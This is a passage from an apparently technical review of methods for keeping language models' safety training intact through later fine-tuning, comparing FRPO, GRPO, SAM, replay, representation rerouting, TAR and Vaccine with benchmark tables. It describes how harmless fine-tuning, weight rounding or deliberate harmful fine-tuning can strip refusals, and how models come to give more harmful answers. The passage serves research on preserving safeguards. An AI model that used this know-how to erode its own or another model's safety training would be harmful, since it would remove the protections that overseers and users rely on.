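| GSM8K | 50.5 | 57.4 | 48.4 | 55.5 | 48.7 | 56.2 |
| MMLU | 55.0 | 53.7 | 54.9 | 54.1 | 55.2 | 54.2 |
| IFEval | 39.6 | 37.2 | 34.4 | 38.0 | 36.6 | 37.0 |
| HumanEval | 28.7 | 23.2 | 32.3 | 24.4 | 31.1 | 24.4 |

The FRPO model gained 7.5 points on GSM8K and the GRPO model gained 7.1, so the FRPO model learned no less mathematics. It finished 0.7 points ahead, a difference of about nine problems out of 1,319, which is well within sampling error. After fine-tuning on Alpaca, the two models also did similarly well on the new task and earned similar helpfulness rewards on UltraFeedback prompts.

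A subtler version of the objection is that the FRPO model reached the same GSM8K score with a smaller overall change. This is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the reward-KL plots show that FRPO also keeps more of the safety reward at the same divergence. However, the capability table covers only Mistral, and none of its tests would detect if a model had started refusing harmless requests that sound dangerous. The helpfulness reward on UltraFeedback would probably miss this too, because few UltraFeedback prompts are requests of that kind.

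FRPO's protection barely extended to coding. After fine-tuning on mathematics, the GRPO model's HumanEval score fell by 7.9 points and the FRPO model's by 6.7, a difference of two problems out of 164. FRPO makes only the rewarded behaviour robust, and safety training did not reward programming. A developer who also wants to preserve coding ability would have to include it in the reward.

### Reinforcement learning for helpfulness

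The objection has more force when the later training is itself reinforcement learning. Sabbaghi and colleagues used ordinary GRPO, with a reward model for helpfulness, to further train Mistral base policies from GRPO and from FRPO with $\lambda$ between 0.2 and 2. They trained each policy on 15,000 prompts from UltraFeedback, which contains complex prompts such as multi-step coding tasks. They again tuned the KL penalty so that each model ended at roughly the same distance from its own base policy.

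These prompts call for long answers, and the models' responses became much longer during training. This carried over to dangerous requests, where the models began to give more detailed harmful answers. StrongREJECT scores got worse for every model. Refusal rates may not show this damage, because a model can comply as often as before but give more harmful answers.

Models trained with a smaller $\lambda$ kept more of their safety but became less helpful, while $\lambda = 2$ and GRPO gave the most helpful models. Sabbaghi and colleagues describe the models as lying on a *Pareto frontier*, meaning that none beat another on both safety and helpfulness. In the SFT experiments, FRPO had preserved safety with no visible downside, but here its models gained less of the new reward at the same KL divergence.

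The paper's explanation for the lower helpfulness is that helpfulness and harmlessness conflict, so a policy with a stable safety reward also resists becoming more helpful. This makes sense for dangerous requests, since a fuller answer is both more "helpful" and more harmful. It makes less sense for coding tasks, because a model can answer them well and still refuse to explain how to build a weapon. If the lower helpfulness comes from tasks like these, FRPO has made the model somewhat harder to teach.

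Comparing the models at equal helpfulness would distinguish between these possibilities. One could stop GRPO training early, when the model is as helpful as the final FRPO model, and compare their safety. If the two are equally safe, FRPO has no advantage over early stopping here. If the GRPO model is already less safe, FRPO has a real advantage even in this setting. Both outcomes are compatible with the models lying on a common frontier at the end of training. Sabbaghi and colleagues call the gain in helpfulness from a larger $\lambda$ slight, so many developers might accept the trade-off anyway.

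### Other safety-trained models

GRPO is the cleanest control, but it was never meant to resist later fine-tuning. Sabbaghi and colleagues therefore also ran the Alpaca test on several public models with other kinds of safety training:

- Llama-3.1-8B has the standard safeguards of a released chat model.
- Llama-3-TAR-refusal comes from a method that repeatedly simulates harmful fine-tuning during training.
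- Llama-3-RR and Mistral-RR use *representation rerouting*, also called circuit breaking, which alters the model's internal activations on harmful content so that its output becomes incoherent.
- Llama-3-derta has training against jailbreaks, which are prompts written to trick a model into complying.

(The revised version of the experiments also has a variant of GRPO with sharpness-aware minimization, which concerns changes to the weights and not to the policy.)

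FRPO had the highest refusal rates on HarmBench after fine-tuning, but on StrongREJECT it at best matched Llama-3-RR. The results may differ because representation rerouting can make Llama-3-RR answer a harmful request with gibberish, which is unhelpful but not an explicit refusal. If the HarmBench measure counts only explicit refusals, it understates Llama-3-RR's safety, and StrongREJECT is the better measure of actual harm. The FRPO models had also trained against the StrongREJECT judge, which should have given them an advantage on that benchmark. So for limiting harm after harmless fine-tuning, Llama-3-RR looks at least as good as FRPO.

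The Llama models differ from the FRPO models in architecture, pretraining and safety data, so comparing them provides little evidence about the training methods. Mistral-RR is a closer match, and FRPO did better than it. TAR is meant to withstand people who deliberately train on harmful data, and Llama-3-derta is meant to withstand jailbreaks. Doing worse than FRPO after a pass over Alpaca doesn't show that they fail at these purposes. All three fine-tuning tasks are harmless, so the results don't show whether FRPO would withstand deliberate attempts to remove its safety training.

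Representation rerouting can protect fewer behaviors than FRPO. It makes outputs incoherent, which is acceptable when the request is for a weapon but cannot preserve a polite tone or the ability to solve equations. FRPO can in principle protect any behavior that a reward function can score.

### Replay as the cheap alternative

The obvious competitor to all of these methods is *replay*, in which the downstream user mixes some of the original safety data into the new training set. Sabbaghi and colleagues include an experiment with 5% of the safety data. If that means 5% of their 2,000 training prompts, it is only 100 prompts, about half of them harmful. The recovery experiments by Guo and colleagues give a reason to expect that even so few would help, since ten safety examples were enough to restore refusals after fine-tuning on 100 harmless ones. (Those examples came after the harmless data,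 though, and not mixed in with them.)

Replay works only if the person doing the fine-tuning knows there is a problem, has the safety data or a substitute, and is willing to use it. Sabbaghi and colleagues argue that downstream methods in general have this weakness, because each protects a model only within its own fine-tuning procedure, which the next user can skip. Replay may well be the simpler choice for a company that fine-tunes its own models. FRPO is more relevant to a developer who releases weights for others to fine-tune. The two can be combined, because FRPO leaves the later training unchanged.

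### Two small models and three runs

Sabbaghi and colleagues average their safety results over three runs. If FRPO and GRPO were equally robust, there would still be a 1 in 20 chance that all three FRPO runs would beat all three GRPO runs, so even a perfect separation on one model and one task would be only moderately convincing. The agreement across two models and several tasks makes the case stronger. However, Sabbaghi and colleagues don't specify whether the three runs repeat the safety training or only the later fine-tuning. If they repeat only the fine-tuning, the averages don't show how much robustness varies between RLHF runs with the same objective, and the smooth pattern in the $\lambda$ sweep is the main evidence that this variation is small.

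It is harder to judge how the results extend to current models. Mistral-v0.1 dates from 2023 and Qwen2.5 from 2024, and both are tiny by 2026 standards. The larger GRPO-trained models lost less reward in later fine-tuning, so FRPO might have less damage to prevent at larger scales. Safety training on 2,000 prompts is also much simpler than the post-training of a commercial model, which combines many rewards and often several rounds of training. With many rewards, the low-scoring responses that dominate FRPO's updates could be formatting failures or reward-model errors instead of safety failures.

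Sabbaghi and colleagues posted the first version of their work on 9 February 2026 and have made their code public. As of October 2026, there appears to be no independent replication, published review or later paper that tests FRPO. A useful replication would repeat the safety training itself several times with each method, and measure both over-refusal and harm after the later fine-tuning. At this scale, that would take fairly little compute.

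## FRPO in mathematics training

Sabbaghi and colleagues also tested FRPO outside safety by training models to solve mathematics problems, fine-tuning them on code, and measuring how much mathematical ability they kept. A program checks the final answer, so the reward is nearly binary. FRPO's update is then simple enough to compare exactly with GRPO's, and this comparison makes the result harder to explain.

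### Mathematics first, then code

Sabbaghi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model already specialized in mathematics, for three passes over the harder problems (levels 3 to 5 of 5) in MATH, a collection of competition problems. They used GRPO for one model and FRPO, with $\lambda$ from 0.1 to 10, for seven others. Then they ran SFT on 25,000 examples from OpenCodeInstruct, a set of programming tasks with solutions.

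In the first attempts, fine-tuning all the weights on code caused a large drop in mathematics performance, so the researchers switched to LoRA with rank 16 for every model. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether FRPO helps when all the weights are fine-tuned.

The table shows percent accuracy on MATH500, a test of 500 MATH problems, and MBPP+, a test of short Python problems. The original model scored 56.6 on MATH500 and 57.4 on MBPP+. The scores after code training are averages over three fine-tuning runs.

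| Training | MATH500 before code | MATH500 after code | MBPP+ before code | MBPP+ after code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 73.0 | 42.3 ± 2 | 57.1 | 62.5 |
| FRPO, λ = 10 | 73.0 | 44.5 ± 3 | 57.9 | 62.2 |
| FRPO, λ = 4 | 73.2 | 61.0 ± 3 | 57.4 | 61.2 |
| FRPO, λ = 2 | 73.0 | 64.5 ± 2 | 57.9 | 62.4 |
| FRPO, λ = 1 | 73.0 | 63.1 ± 2 | 58.2 | 62.0 |
| FRPO, λ = 0.5 | 73.4 | 53.6 ± 2 | 57.9 | 61.8 |
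| FRPO, λ = 0.2 | 73.4 | 59.3 ± 4 | 57.1 | 61.7 |
| FRPO, λ = 0.1 | 71.6 | 54.6 ± 3 | 57.7 | 61.7 |

The paper's introduction claims that FRPO keeps "22% higher accuracy", meaning 22 percentage points (64.5% against 42.3%). In relative terms, the FRPO model solved about 52% more problems. Its MBPP+ score was within 0.1 points of the GRPO model's, so by that measure it didn't achieve this by learning less code.

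GRPO's 42.3% is also 14 points below the original model's score, so code training removed more than reinforcement learning had added. Testing the original model after the same code training would help explain this loss. If its score also fell to about 42%, GRPO training gave no lasting benefit, but if it stayed near 55%, GRPO made the model more fragile.

### A lambda ten times as large

The best $\lambda$ was 2, compared with 0.2 in safety training. Sabbaghi and colleagues attribute this to the spread of the rewards, which had a standard deviation of about 0.5 at the end of mathematics training and about 0.05 at the end of safety training. With a spread of 0.5 and the same radii as before, 0.02 to 0.3, the rule for $\lambda$ gives

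$$\frac{0.5}{\sqrt{2\times 0.3}} \approx 0.65 \qquad\text{to}\qquad \frac{0.5}{\sqrt{2\times 0.02}} = 2.5$$

The two best values, 1 and 2, lie in this interval, so the rule has modest success in predicting the direction and rough size of the change between two very different rewards. But the interval has the same mismatch between nats per token and nats per response as the safety interval, and a spread of 0.5 is probably too high. The total reward is 0.8 times a correctness score plus 0.2 times a format score, and these averaged about 0.7 and 0.9 by the end of training. If both scores are 0 or 1 for each response, the standard deviation of the total can't exceed 0.43. The spread should also exclude differences between easy and hard problems, because the rule uses the spread among answers to the same problem. If those differences made up half of the variance, the spread would be about 0.3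 and the interval would be 0.39 to 1.5, which excludes the best value, 2.

### What FRPO changes when answers are right or wrong

Suppose for now that a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, and that a fraction $f$ of the answers in a group are wrong. GRPO, without the division by the standard deviation, gives every correct answer the coefficient $f$ and every wrong answer $-(1-f)$. FRPO also has one coefficient for all the correct answers and another for all the wrong ones, and its baseline makes the coefficients in a group add up to zero. The only freedom left is a common factor. Before the jackknife correction, and for the first update on a batch, this factor is

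$$m(f) = \frac{\lambda\,(e^{1/\lambda}-1)}{1+f\,(e^{1/\lambda}-1)}$$

On any single problem, FRPO updates the model in the same direction as GRPO and differs only in how much weight it gives the problem. With $\lambda = 2$ and groups of eight answers, it multiplies GRPO's update by about 1.20 when one answer is wrong and 0.83 when seven are. The jackknife changes these factors to about 1.46 and 0.90, which still apply equally to every answer in a group. Part of that change is a uniform increase by a factor of 8/7, which would remain even at an infinite $\lambda$ and acts much like a slightly higher learning rate. Sabbaghi and colleagues don't report this calculation, but it follows from their update rule.

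Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, describe a whole family of such algorithms. With right-or-wrong rewards, each one maximizes the average of some increasing function of $p$, the probability that the model solves a problem. For GRPO as used here, the function is $p$ itself. For FRPO, with enough samples, it is

$$h(p) = -\lambda\log\big(1-p\,(1-e^{-1/\lambda})\big)$$

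At $\lambda = 2$, the slope of $h$ rises from 0.79 for a problem the model never solves to 1.30 for one it always solves, so FRPO favors problems that are nearly solved. *SoftmaxGRPO*, by Hernandez, Koo and colleagues (2026), instead favors hard problems, because its exponential weights grow with the reward. Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer any such function to plain $p$, though they say the practical effects are hard to guess when there are many problems.

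Because the slope rises with $p$, FRPO also favors consistency. At the same average accuracy, a model that always solves 73% of the problems and never solves the rest scores higher under its objective than one that solves every problem 73% of the time. If the theory is right, the FRPO models should have more problems on which all their sampled answers are right or all are wrong, which a single accuracy figure can't show.

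### Whether so mild a reweighting could matter

FRPO might consolidate nearly solved problems by giving the model extra practice on them, so that it can still solve them after the code training. *DARO* (2025) warns that GRPO-type methods risk forgetting easy problems because they give them little weight. *DisCO* (2025) points out that, in the version of GRPO without division by the standard deviation, a problem's total weight is proportional to $p(1-p)$. A group with one wrong answer therefore gets 44% of the weight of an evenly split group. FRPO at $\lambda = 2$ raises this to about 54%.

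However, much stronger reweighting made no notable difference to accuracy when Heckel, Soltanolkotabi and Thramboulidis (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on MATH. Their scheme, from *Asymmetric Prompt Weighting for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, gives a problem solved once in eight tries seven times the weight of one solved seven times in eight. For FRPO at $\lambda = 2$, the corresponding ratio is 1.45 before the jackknife, in the opposite direction. The scheme did raise accuracy by about 6 points in runs that began with almost no correct answers. They didn't test how much accuracy remained after later fine-tuning, so their result is only indirect evidence, and the FRPO models were also no more accurate than the GRPO model before the code training.

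The results across $\lambda$ are a bigger problem for this explanation. When $\lambda$ falls from 10 to 4, accuracy after code training rises by 16.5 points, but the weights barely change. The factor for a group with one wrong answer rises from 1.04 to 1.10, and the factor for a group with seven falls from 0.96 to 0.91. When $\lambda$ falls from 2 to 0.2, the ratio between the two factors grows from 1.45 to 6.7, and accuracy falls by 5 points. Training could be so sensitive that a 6% change in the weights produces almost the full effect and much larger changes reduce it, but then the results would probably also depend on the random seed.

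### The format reward and other differences

The reward depended on format as well as correctness. A response got the format score if it contained exactly one final answer in \boxed{}, the LaTeX command that draws a frame around the answer. A correct boxed answer earned 1, a wrong boxed answer 0.2, and a wrong answer without a box 0. With three reward levels, FRPO is no longer exactly a reweighting of problems. Hernandez and colleagues show that, with small groups, their mirror-image update does not in general follow any single objective.

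At $\lambda = 2$, though, FRPO differs only slightly from GRPO. In a group with six correct boxed answers, one wrong boxed answer and one wrong answer without a box, FRPO's coefficients before the jackknife are respectively 1.11, 1.06 and 1.14 times GRPO's, so FRPO pushes slightly harder against the missing box. Among boxed answers, the reward gap between right and wrong is only 0.8, which brings the factors for one and seven wrong answers even closer to 1 (1.16 and 0.86).

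Answer format could matter more in the test than in the training. If the program that scores MATH500 reads only boxed answers, a model that learned from code training to state its answer elsewhere would lose points without having become worse at mathematics. *Same Answer, New Box* (Lyu, 2026) found that format can also inflate a gain. On a multiple-choice science test, reinforcement learning appeared to improve Qwen2.5-7B by 30.6 points when only boxed answers were read, but by 9.8 points when a second program also read answers in the text. On MATH500 the effect was close to zero because the models boxed nearly all their answers both before and after reinforcement learning, but Lyu didn't fine-tune any of them on code. Rescoring the existing outputs with a more tolerant program would show whether format lowered the scores, without any further training.

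FRPO's altered clipping alone is unlikely to be the explanation, because the model with $\lambda = 10$ did so poorly. It is harder to rule out that the models moved different distances during reinforcement learning, which can also affect robustness. Sabbaghi and colleagues matched these distances in safety training, but in mathematics they used the same small $\beta$ of $10^{-4}$ throughout and didn't report the distances. They also lowered the learning rate from $6\times10^{-6}$ to $5\times10^{-6}$ for $\lambda$ of 0.5 and below, exactly where accuracy after code training drops from 63.1% to 53.6%.

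A 22-point difference on MATH500 is weaker evidence of a difference in mathematical ability for Qwen2.5-Math-7B than it would be for most other models. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty rewards, training this model with random rewards raised its MATH500 score by 21.4 points, against 29.1 with correct rewards. One explanation is that the model had seen the test before. Given the first 60% of a problem's text, it could reconstruct the rest for more than half of MATH500. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) found that on newly generated arithmetic problems, only correct rewards gave steady improvement.

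### Which runs to repeat

The ± values in the table measure variation between fine-tuning runs, not between reinforcement-learning runs with different seeds. The table appears to contain only one reinforcement-learning run per method and value of $\lambda$. As $\lambda$ decreases from 1 to 0.1, accuracy after code training falls from 63.1% to 53.6%, rises to 59.3% and falls again to 54.6%. In safety training, robustness rose to a single peak and then declined. The less regular pattern here looks like variation between reinforcement-learning runs, perhaps of several percentage points.

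Such variation can be small on the task that a model has just learned. In *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026), repeated runs that trained 7-billion-parameter models to write code had a standard deviation of 0.7 to 1.0 points. The eight mathematics models were also within 2 points of each other before the code training, but they were 22 points apart after it. Similar scores on the trained task are evidently a poor predictor of how much of that performance a model will keep after later training.

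The two lowest of the eight scores belong to GRPO and to FRPO with $\lambda = 10$, which are almost the same method. If the scores were in random order, these two would be the lowest one time in 28. This is some evidence that $\lambda$ matters, although the pattern was noticed after the fact.

The most useful repeat would be five reinforcement-learning runs each with GRPO and with FRPO at $\lambda = 2$, followed by identical code training. If the methods were equally robust, all five FRPO models would beat all five GRPO models by chance only once in 252 times. If FRPO did win, a third set of runs could use ordinary GRPO, including its clipping, but multiply each group's advantages by the factor FRPO would have applied, with the jackknife included. If those models kept as much mathematical ability as the FRPO models, the mild reweighting would be enough to explain FRPO's robustness. If they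 fell back to about 42%, the explanation would have to be the clipping or the small departure introduced by the format reward.

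## Flatness in parameter space: sharpness-aware minimisation

The KL ball behind FRPO is defined by the model's outputs. Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), which Foret and colleagues proposed in 2020 to help networks generalize to new data, puts the ball around the weights instead:

$$\min_\theta\;\max_{\|v\|\le\delta}\;L(\theta+v)$$

Here $L$ is the training loss, $v$ is a change to the weights, and $\delta$ is the maximum Euclidean length of $v$. In reinforcement learning, $L$ is minus the expected reward, so the inner problem is to find the nearby weights with the lowest expected reward.

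This inner problem has no closed-form solution like the exponential tilt, so SAM approximates it. Each update takes two steps:

1. Compute the gradient at the current weights and move a distance $\delta$ uphill, to a nearby point with a higher loss: $v = \delta\,\nabla L(\theta)/\|\nabla L(\theta)\|$.
2. Compute the gradient at that worse point, return to the original weights, and descend with the new gradient: $\theta \leftarrow \theta - \alpha\,\nabla L(\theta+v)$, where $\alpha$ is the learning rate.

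(The extra gradient roughly doubles the compute per update.)

To see why this leads to flat regions, take a loss with two weights, $L = \tfrac12 a^2b^2$. The loss is zero wherever $a = 0$, so that line is the floor of a valley, and the curvature across the valley is $b^2$. Ordinary gradient descent stops once it reaches the floor. SAM, with $b = 2$ and $\delta = 0.1$, first steps up the valley wall to about $a = 0.1$. The gradient there has a component $a^2b = 0.02$ along the valley, so the descent step lowers $b$ slightly. Over many updates the weights drift along the floor to where the valley is wider. (Exactly on the floor there is no uphill direction, but the noise in real training keeps the weights slightly off it.)

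### Distance and curvature

Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, use a second-order expansion to connect flatness with forgetting. If later training changes the weights by $\Delta$, the original loss becomes

$$L(\theta+\Delta) \approx L(\theta) + \nabla L(\theta)^\top\Delta + \tfrac12\,\Delta^\top H\,\Delta$$

where $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. After long pretraining the gradient is small, which leaves

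$$\text{forgetting} \approx \tfrac12\,\|\Delta\|^2\,\kappa, \qquad \kappa = \frac{\Delta^\top H\,\Delta}{\|\Delta\|^2}$$

The number $\kappa$ is the curvature in the direction of fine-tuning. Moving twice as far quadruples the forgetting, and halving the curvature halves it. (Springer and colleagues' estimate of lost refusals has the same form, with the Fisher matrix in place of $H$.)

Dropping the gradient term is harder to justify after RLHF. The training objective is the reward minus a KL penalty, so at the optimum the gradients of the reward and the penalty balance, but neither need be zero. If they aren't zero, fine-tuning that pulls the policy back towards the reference policy would reduce the reward in proportion to the distance moved, even if the curvature were low.

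### Sharpness-aware pretraining

Watts and colleagues applied SAM to pretraining, not RLHF. They trained models of 20, 60 and 150 million parameters on 4 to 192 billion tokens of web text, with either AdamW, the standard optimizer, or AdamW plus SAM. They then fine-tuned the models on code (StarCoder), mathematics (GSM8K and StackMathQA), general instructions (Tülu-3) or music (MusicPile), at a wide range of learning rates. They measured forgetting as the rise in loss on web text and compared models with the same loss on the new data, so a model couldn't look robust just by learning less.

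SAM reduced forgetting at all three model sizes. The headline 80% reduction comes from the 60-million-parameter model trained on 192 billion tokens and fine-tuned on StarCoder, where the web-text loss rose by 0.1 with SAM and 0.5 without it. The benefit was smallest on Tülu-3, possibly because its text is closer to the pretraining data, and it grew with the amount of pretraining. The 192-billion-token run used 3,200 tokens per parameter, a ratio similar to that of OLMo-2-1B, a released model with about a billion parameters and 4 trillion training tokens.

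Watts and colleagues found that SAM checkpoints forgot less than AdamW checkpoints with the same pretraining loss. They matched the losses because SAM models often had a slightly worse loss before fine-tuning, and earlier work had found that very long pretraining makes models more fragile, so SAM might have helped only by acting as early stopping. On three of the five datasets, the AdamW models became more fragile once their pretraining loss fell to around 3.43, while the SAM models kept improving.

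A higher peak learning rate, up to ten times the value that gave the best pretraining loss, had similar benefits without SAM. So did shortening the period at the end of training in which the learning rate falls. A period of 5% of training gave the least forgetting, although 20% gave the best pretraining loss. The optimizer settings that look best before fine-tuning are not always best afterwards, which is also a reason to match learning rates carefully when comparing RLHF methods.

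In a larger test, Watts and colleagues continued training the pretrained OLMo-2-1B for 50 billion tokens, with AdamW in one run and SAM in the other. The models averaged 43.2 and 42.9, respectively, across ten benchmarks. After fine-tuning on the MetaMath dataset, the SAM model's average had dropped 31% less than the AdamW model's, with both drops measured from 43.2. The drop was 22% smaller for StackMathQA and 35% smaller for Tülu-3. The paper's results section reports better robustness on all four datasets, but its conclusion reports no improvement on the fourth, MusicPile. With only one training run per optimizer, it is hard to know how much these percentages would vary.

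Watts and colleagues checked whether curvature explains the gains, using the 60-million-parameter models fine-tuned on StarCoder. As expected, curvature in the direction of fine-tuning was lower with SAM and with higher peak learning rates. The quadratic formula usually predicted more forgetting than occurred, so they treat it as an approximate upper bound. It was least accurate for AdamW models with long pretraining, which forget most. Watts and colleagues conclude that SAM helps by flattening the loss and not by shortening the distance moved, but lower curvature doesn't rule out a shorter distance as well.

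The paper lists reinforcement learning, preference training and adapters such as LoRA as open questions. Its experiments measure knowledge from pretraining, so it is also unclear whether refusals would benefit in the same way.

### Rounding and random noise

Quantization, like fine-tuning, changes a model's weights after training. It rounds them to fewer bits so that the model needs less memory. Watts and colleagues rounded both OLMo-2-1B variants to 4 bits, and the SAM model lost 40% less of its benchmark average. Most of this difference comes from a single benchmark, as the table shows. Scores are in percent, and the average of the other nine benchmarks is calculated from the published scores.

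| Benchmarks | AdamW, before | AdamW, 4-bit | SAM, before | SAM, 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All ten | 43.2 | 38.9 | 42.9 | 40.6 |
| GSM8K | 44.0 | 21.6 | 42.5 | 35.2 |
| Other nine | 43.1 | 40.8 | 43.0 | 41.2 |

GSM8K accounts for about 80% of the gap between the two 4-bit models. On the other nine benchmarks, SAM's advantage shrinks from 40% to about 17%. The small models still support the general finding. For the 60-million-parameter models with the longest pretraining, SAM cut the damage from 4-bit rounding by a factor of two to three and made them less sensitive to random noise in the weights.

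Rounding a model's weights can also weaken its refusals. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned but Fragile*, tested Llama-3-8B-Instruct on harmful requests from HarmBench. Rounding the weights to 4 bits raised the share of harmful answers from 10.7% to 21.0%, but lowered average accuracy on eleven general tasks only from 67.8% to 65.3%. Random noise at the strongest level raised harmful answers to 16.7%, but it also lowered general accuracy to 59.9% and made the model much worse at predicting ordinary text. Generic weight changes can evidently hurt safety, but this experiment doesn't suggest that random changes hurt a model's safety much more than its other abilities.

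The remedy that Liu and colleagues propose is related to SAM but replaces the worst nearby point with an average over random ones. After ordinary safety training, they shift the weights by a small random amount $\beta v$ (with $\beta$ now the size of the shift, not the strength of a KL penalty), shift them by the same amount in the opposite direction, and compare the losses:

$$\hat g = \frac{L(\theta+\beta v)-L(\theta-\beta v)}{2\beta}\,v$$

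Gradient descent with this estimate minimizes the average loss over random shifts, which for small $\beta$ is about $L(\theta) + \tfrac{\beta^2}{2}\mathrm{Tr}(H)$. The trace sums the curvatures in all directions, so this method also favors flat regions.

The random-shift phase had modest effects. With 4-bit weights, a hundred steps of ordinary safety training had already lowered the rate of harmful answers from 21.0% to 9.0%, and the random-shift phase lowered it to 6.7%. Under the strongest weight noise, the phase made no difference, even though it trains on random weight changes. A variant that adjusted only the most sensitive layers helped slightly under noise (from 12.0% to 10.7%) but not with 4-bit weights. These experiments tested rounding and noise, so they are only indirect evidence about later fine-tuning.

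### Flat reward in reinforcement learning

*Flat Reward in Policy Parameter Space Implies Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Lee and Yoon, 2025) combined SAM with PPO to control simulated robots. In one illustration, an agent has to reach a goal on the far side of two obstacles. With ordinary PPO it takes the shortest route, through a narrow gap where a small movement error causes a collision, while with SAM it keeps a wider margin from the obstacles. The paper also reports that SAM made simulated walking and running robots more robust to changes in their actions, their surroundings and the reward.

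They back this with a proposition. Suppose that no weight change of length up to $E$ alters the expected reward. The policy then tolerates shifts in its actions up to some size $\Delta^*$, with

$$\Delta^* \le \|J\|\,E + O(E^2)$$

where $J$ is the matrix of derivatives of the policy's average action with respect to the weights. But this is an upper limit on the tolerated shift, and a guarantee needs a lower one. As stated, the inequality would hold even if the policy tolerated no shift at all. A weight change $v$ shifts the average action by about $Jv$. Weight changes of length $E$ can therefore produce every small action shift only up to $E$ times the smallest singular value of $J$, which is the factor by which $J$ stretches the directions it stretches least. The norm $\|J\|$ is the largest singular value. The intuition behind the proposition is reasonable, but the formula doesn't establish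 it.

The argument is also hard to transfer to language models, because a robot's action is a list of numbers that we can change slightly, whereas a response is text. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, extend Lee and Yoon's result to reward models and acknowledge this problem, since their proof needs a distance between responses. For later fine-tuning, though, we don't need to reason about actions. Fine-tuning changes the weights directly, so a reward that stays flat under weight changes is already what we want.

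### GRPO with SAM against FRPO

Sabbaghi and colleagues compared SAM with FRPO directly. They added SAM to GRPO, trained a model for safety in the same setting as the GRPO and FRPO models, and fine-tuned it on GSM8K. The model kept more of its safety reward than the one trained with GRPO alone, but less than the FRPO model with $\lambda = 0.2$. When they mixed a little safety data into the GSM8K training, FRPO again kept more than either GRPO or GRPO with SAM.

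So flatness in the weights seems to help after RLHF. The ranking of SAM below FRPO is less certain, because Sabbaghi and colleagues left SAM's radius at a default of 0.05, whereas FRPO's $\lambda$ came from a sweep that measured the safety reward after later fine-tuning. Watts and colleagues had chosen 0.05 in small pretraining experiments, and there is little reason to expect it to suit reinforcement learning on a 7-billion-parameter model.

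Sabbaghi and colleagues argue that SAM's results are sensitive to the radius and get worse when it is too large. That may be a practical disadvantage, but it is also a reason not to judge SAM by a single radius. They also argue that SAM's perturbation ball is mainly relevant to generalization and not to continual learning, but the pretraining results they cite from Watts and colleagues are evidence against this.

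They also object that the weight ball includes irrelevant changes, while the KL ball directly restricts the shift in outputs. But changes that don't affect the outputs are harmless in a max-min objective, because they don't lower the reward and so are never the worst case. The more serious problem is that both balls contain changes that ruin the reward but that no ordinary fine-tuning would make, and guarding against these wastes effort.

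Their most convincing argument is that SAM's ball doesn't cover all the policies that later fine-tuning can reach. A step of AdamW changes each weight by up to roughly the learning rate. At the rate of $6\times10^{-6}$ that they used on GSM8K, a single step on 7 billion weights can cover a distance of

$$6\times10^{-6}\times\sqrt{7\times10^9} \approx 0.5$$

which is ten times SAM's radius. (They don't name the optimizer, but AdamW is the usual choice.) SAM can still help outside its ball by lowering the curvature, as it did in pretraining, but its objective says nothing directly about weights that far away.

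LoRA probably put SAM at a further disadvantage. Sabbaghi and colleagues used LoRA with rank 64 in all their safety training, so SAM presumably perturbed only the small added matrices. The later fine-tuning on GSM8K changed all the weights, including in directions that no change to those matrices could produce. A fairer comparison would perturb the full weights, choose the radius on Alpaca, as Sabbaghi and colleagues did with $\lambda$, and test on GSM8K.

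### Changes that only one ball contains

Under the Fisher approximation that Springer and colleagues use, a weight change of length 0.05 along an eigenvector of the Fisher matrix with eigenvalue $f$ produces about $0.00125f$ nats of KL divergence. If $f$ is above 240, the change is outside a KL ball of radius 0.3 but still inside SAM's ball. In a direction where $f$ is close to zero, the weights can move far outside SAM's ball with hardly any effect on the outputs.

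The KL ball does not measure how easy a change is to make. Consider a tiny network that multiplies its input by two weights, $a$ and $b$. The settings $(1, 1)$ and $(10, 0.1)$ compute the same function, so FRPO would score them equally. But adding 0.05 to $b$ changes the product from 1 to 1.05 at $(1, 1)$ and from 1 to 1.5 at $(10, 0.1)$. A small step of plain gradient descent on the same new data would also change the product about 50 times as much at $(10, 0.1)$. Critics of sharpness measures often use such examples to show that sharpness depends on which weights represent the function. This dependence is partly an advantage for later fine-tuning, because fine-tuning starts from the actual weights.

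SAM might also detect failures too rare to appear in FRPO's groups of eight responses, because the same failures could be much more common at the perturbed weights. This works only if SAM samples new responses from the perturbed policy, and Sabbaghi and colleagues don't specify whether their implementation did. If SAM reuses the original responses, it misses these rare failures just as FRPO does.

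One could also combine the two methods by applying SAM's two steps to FRPO's objective, which would penalize both low-scoring responses and steep directions in the weights. Sabbaghi and colleagues tested SAM only with GRPO.

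## Simulating later fine-tuning during alignment: Vaccine and TAR

SAM and FRPO train against the worst point in a ball around the model, without trying to predict what later fine-tuning will do. Two methods from 2024 simulate the effects of that fine-tuning during safety training. Vaccine disturbs the model's internal activations in the way that most damages its safe answers. Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR) goes further by fine-tuning copies of the model, then adjusting the original so that such copies stay safe. Both methods are meant to protect against fine-tuning on harmful data, whereas FRPO is meant for harmless data.

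### Vaccine

Each layer of a language model turns its input into a list of numbers, the hidden embedding, and passes it to the next layer. Huang, Hu and Liu (2024), in *Vaccine*, fine-tuned a safety-trained Llama-2-7B on data with a growing share of harmful examples. The larger the share, the further the embeddings of the original safety data moved. If a layer multiplies its input $x$ by a matrix $W$, and fine-tuning changes the matrix by $\Delta W$, the output becomes

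$$(W+\Delta W)\,x = Wx + \varepsilon, \qquad \varepsilon = \Delta W\,x$$

The next layer therefore receives the old embedding plus an extra vector. Vaccine trains the model to give safe answers even when such vectors are present:

$$\min_\theta\;\max_{\|\varepsilon\|\le\delta}\;\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} L(\theta,\varepsilon;\,x_i,y_i)$$

Here $\varepsilon = (\varepsilon_1,\dots,\varepsilon_K)$ contains one vector for each of the $K$ layers, $\delta$ limits their combined length, and $L$ is the usual SFT loss on a harmful prompt $x_i$ with a safe response $y_i$. One training step works as follows:

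1. Run the model on a batch and compute $g_k$, the gradient of the loss with respect to the output of layer $k$.
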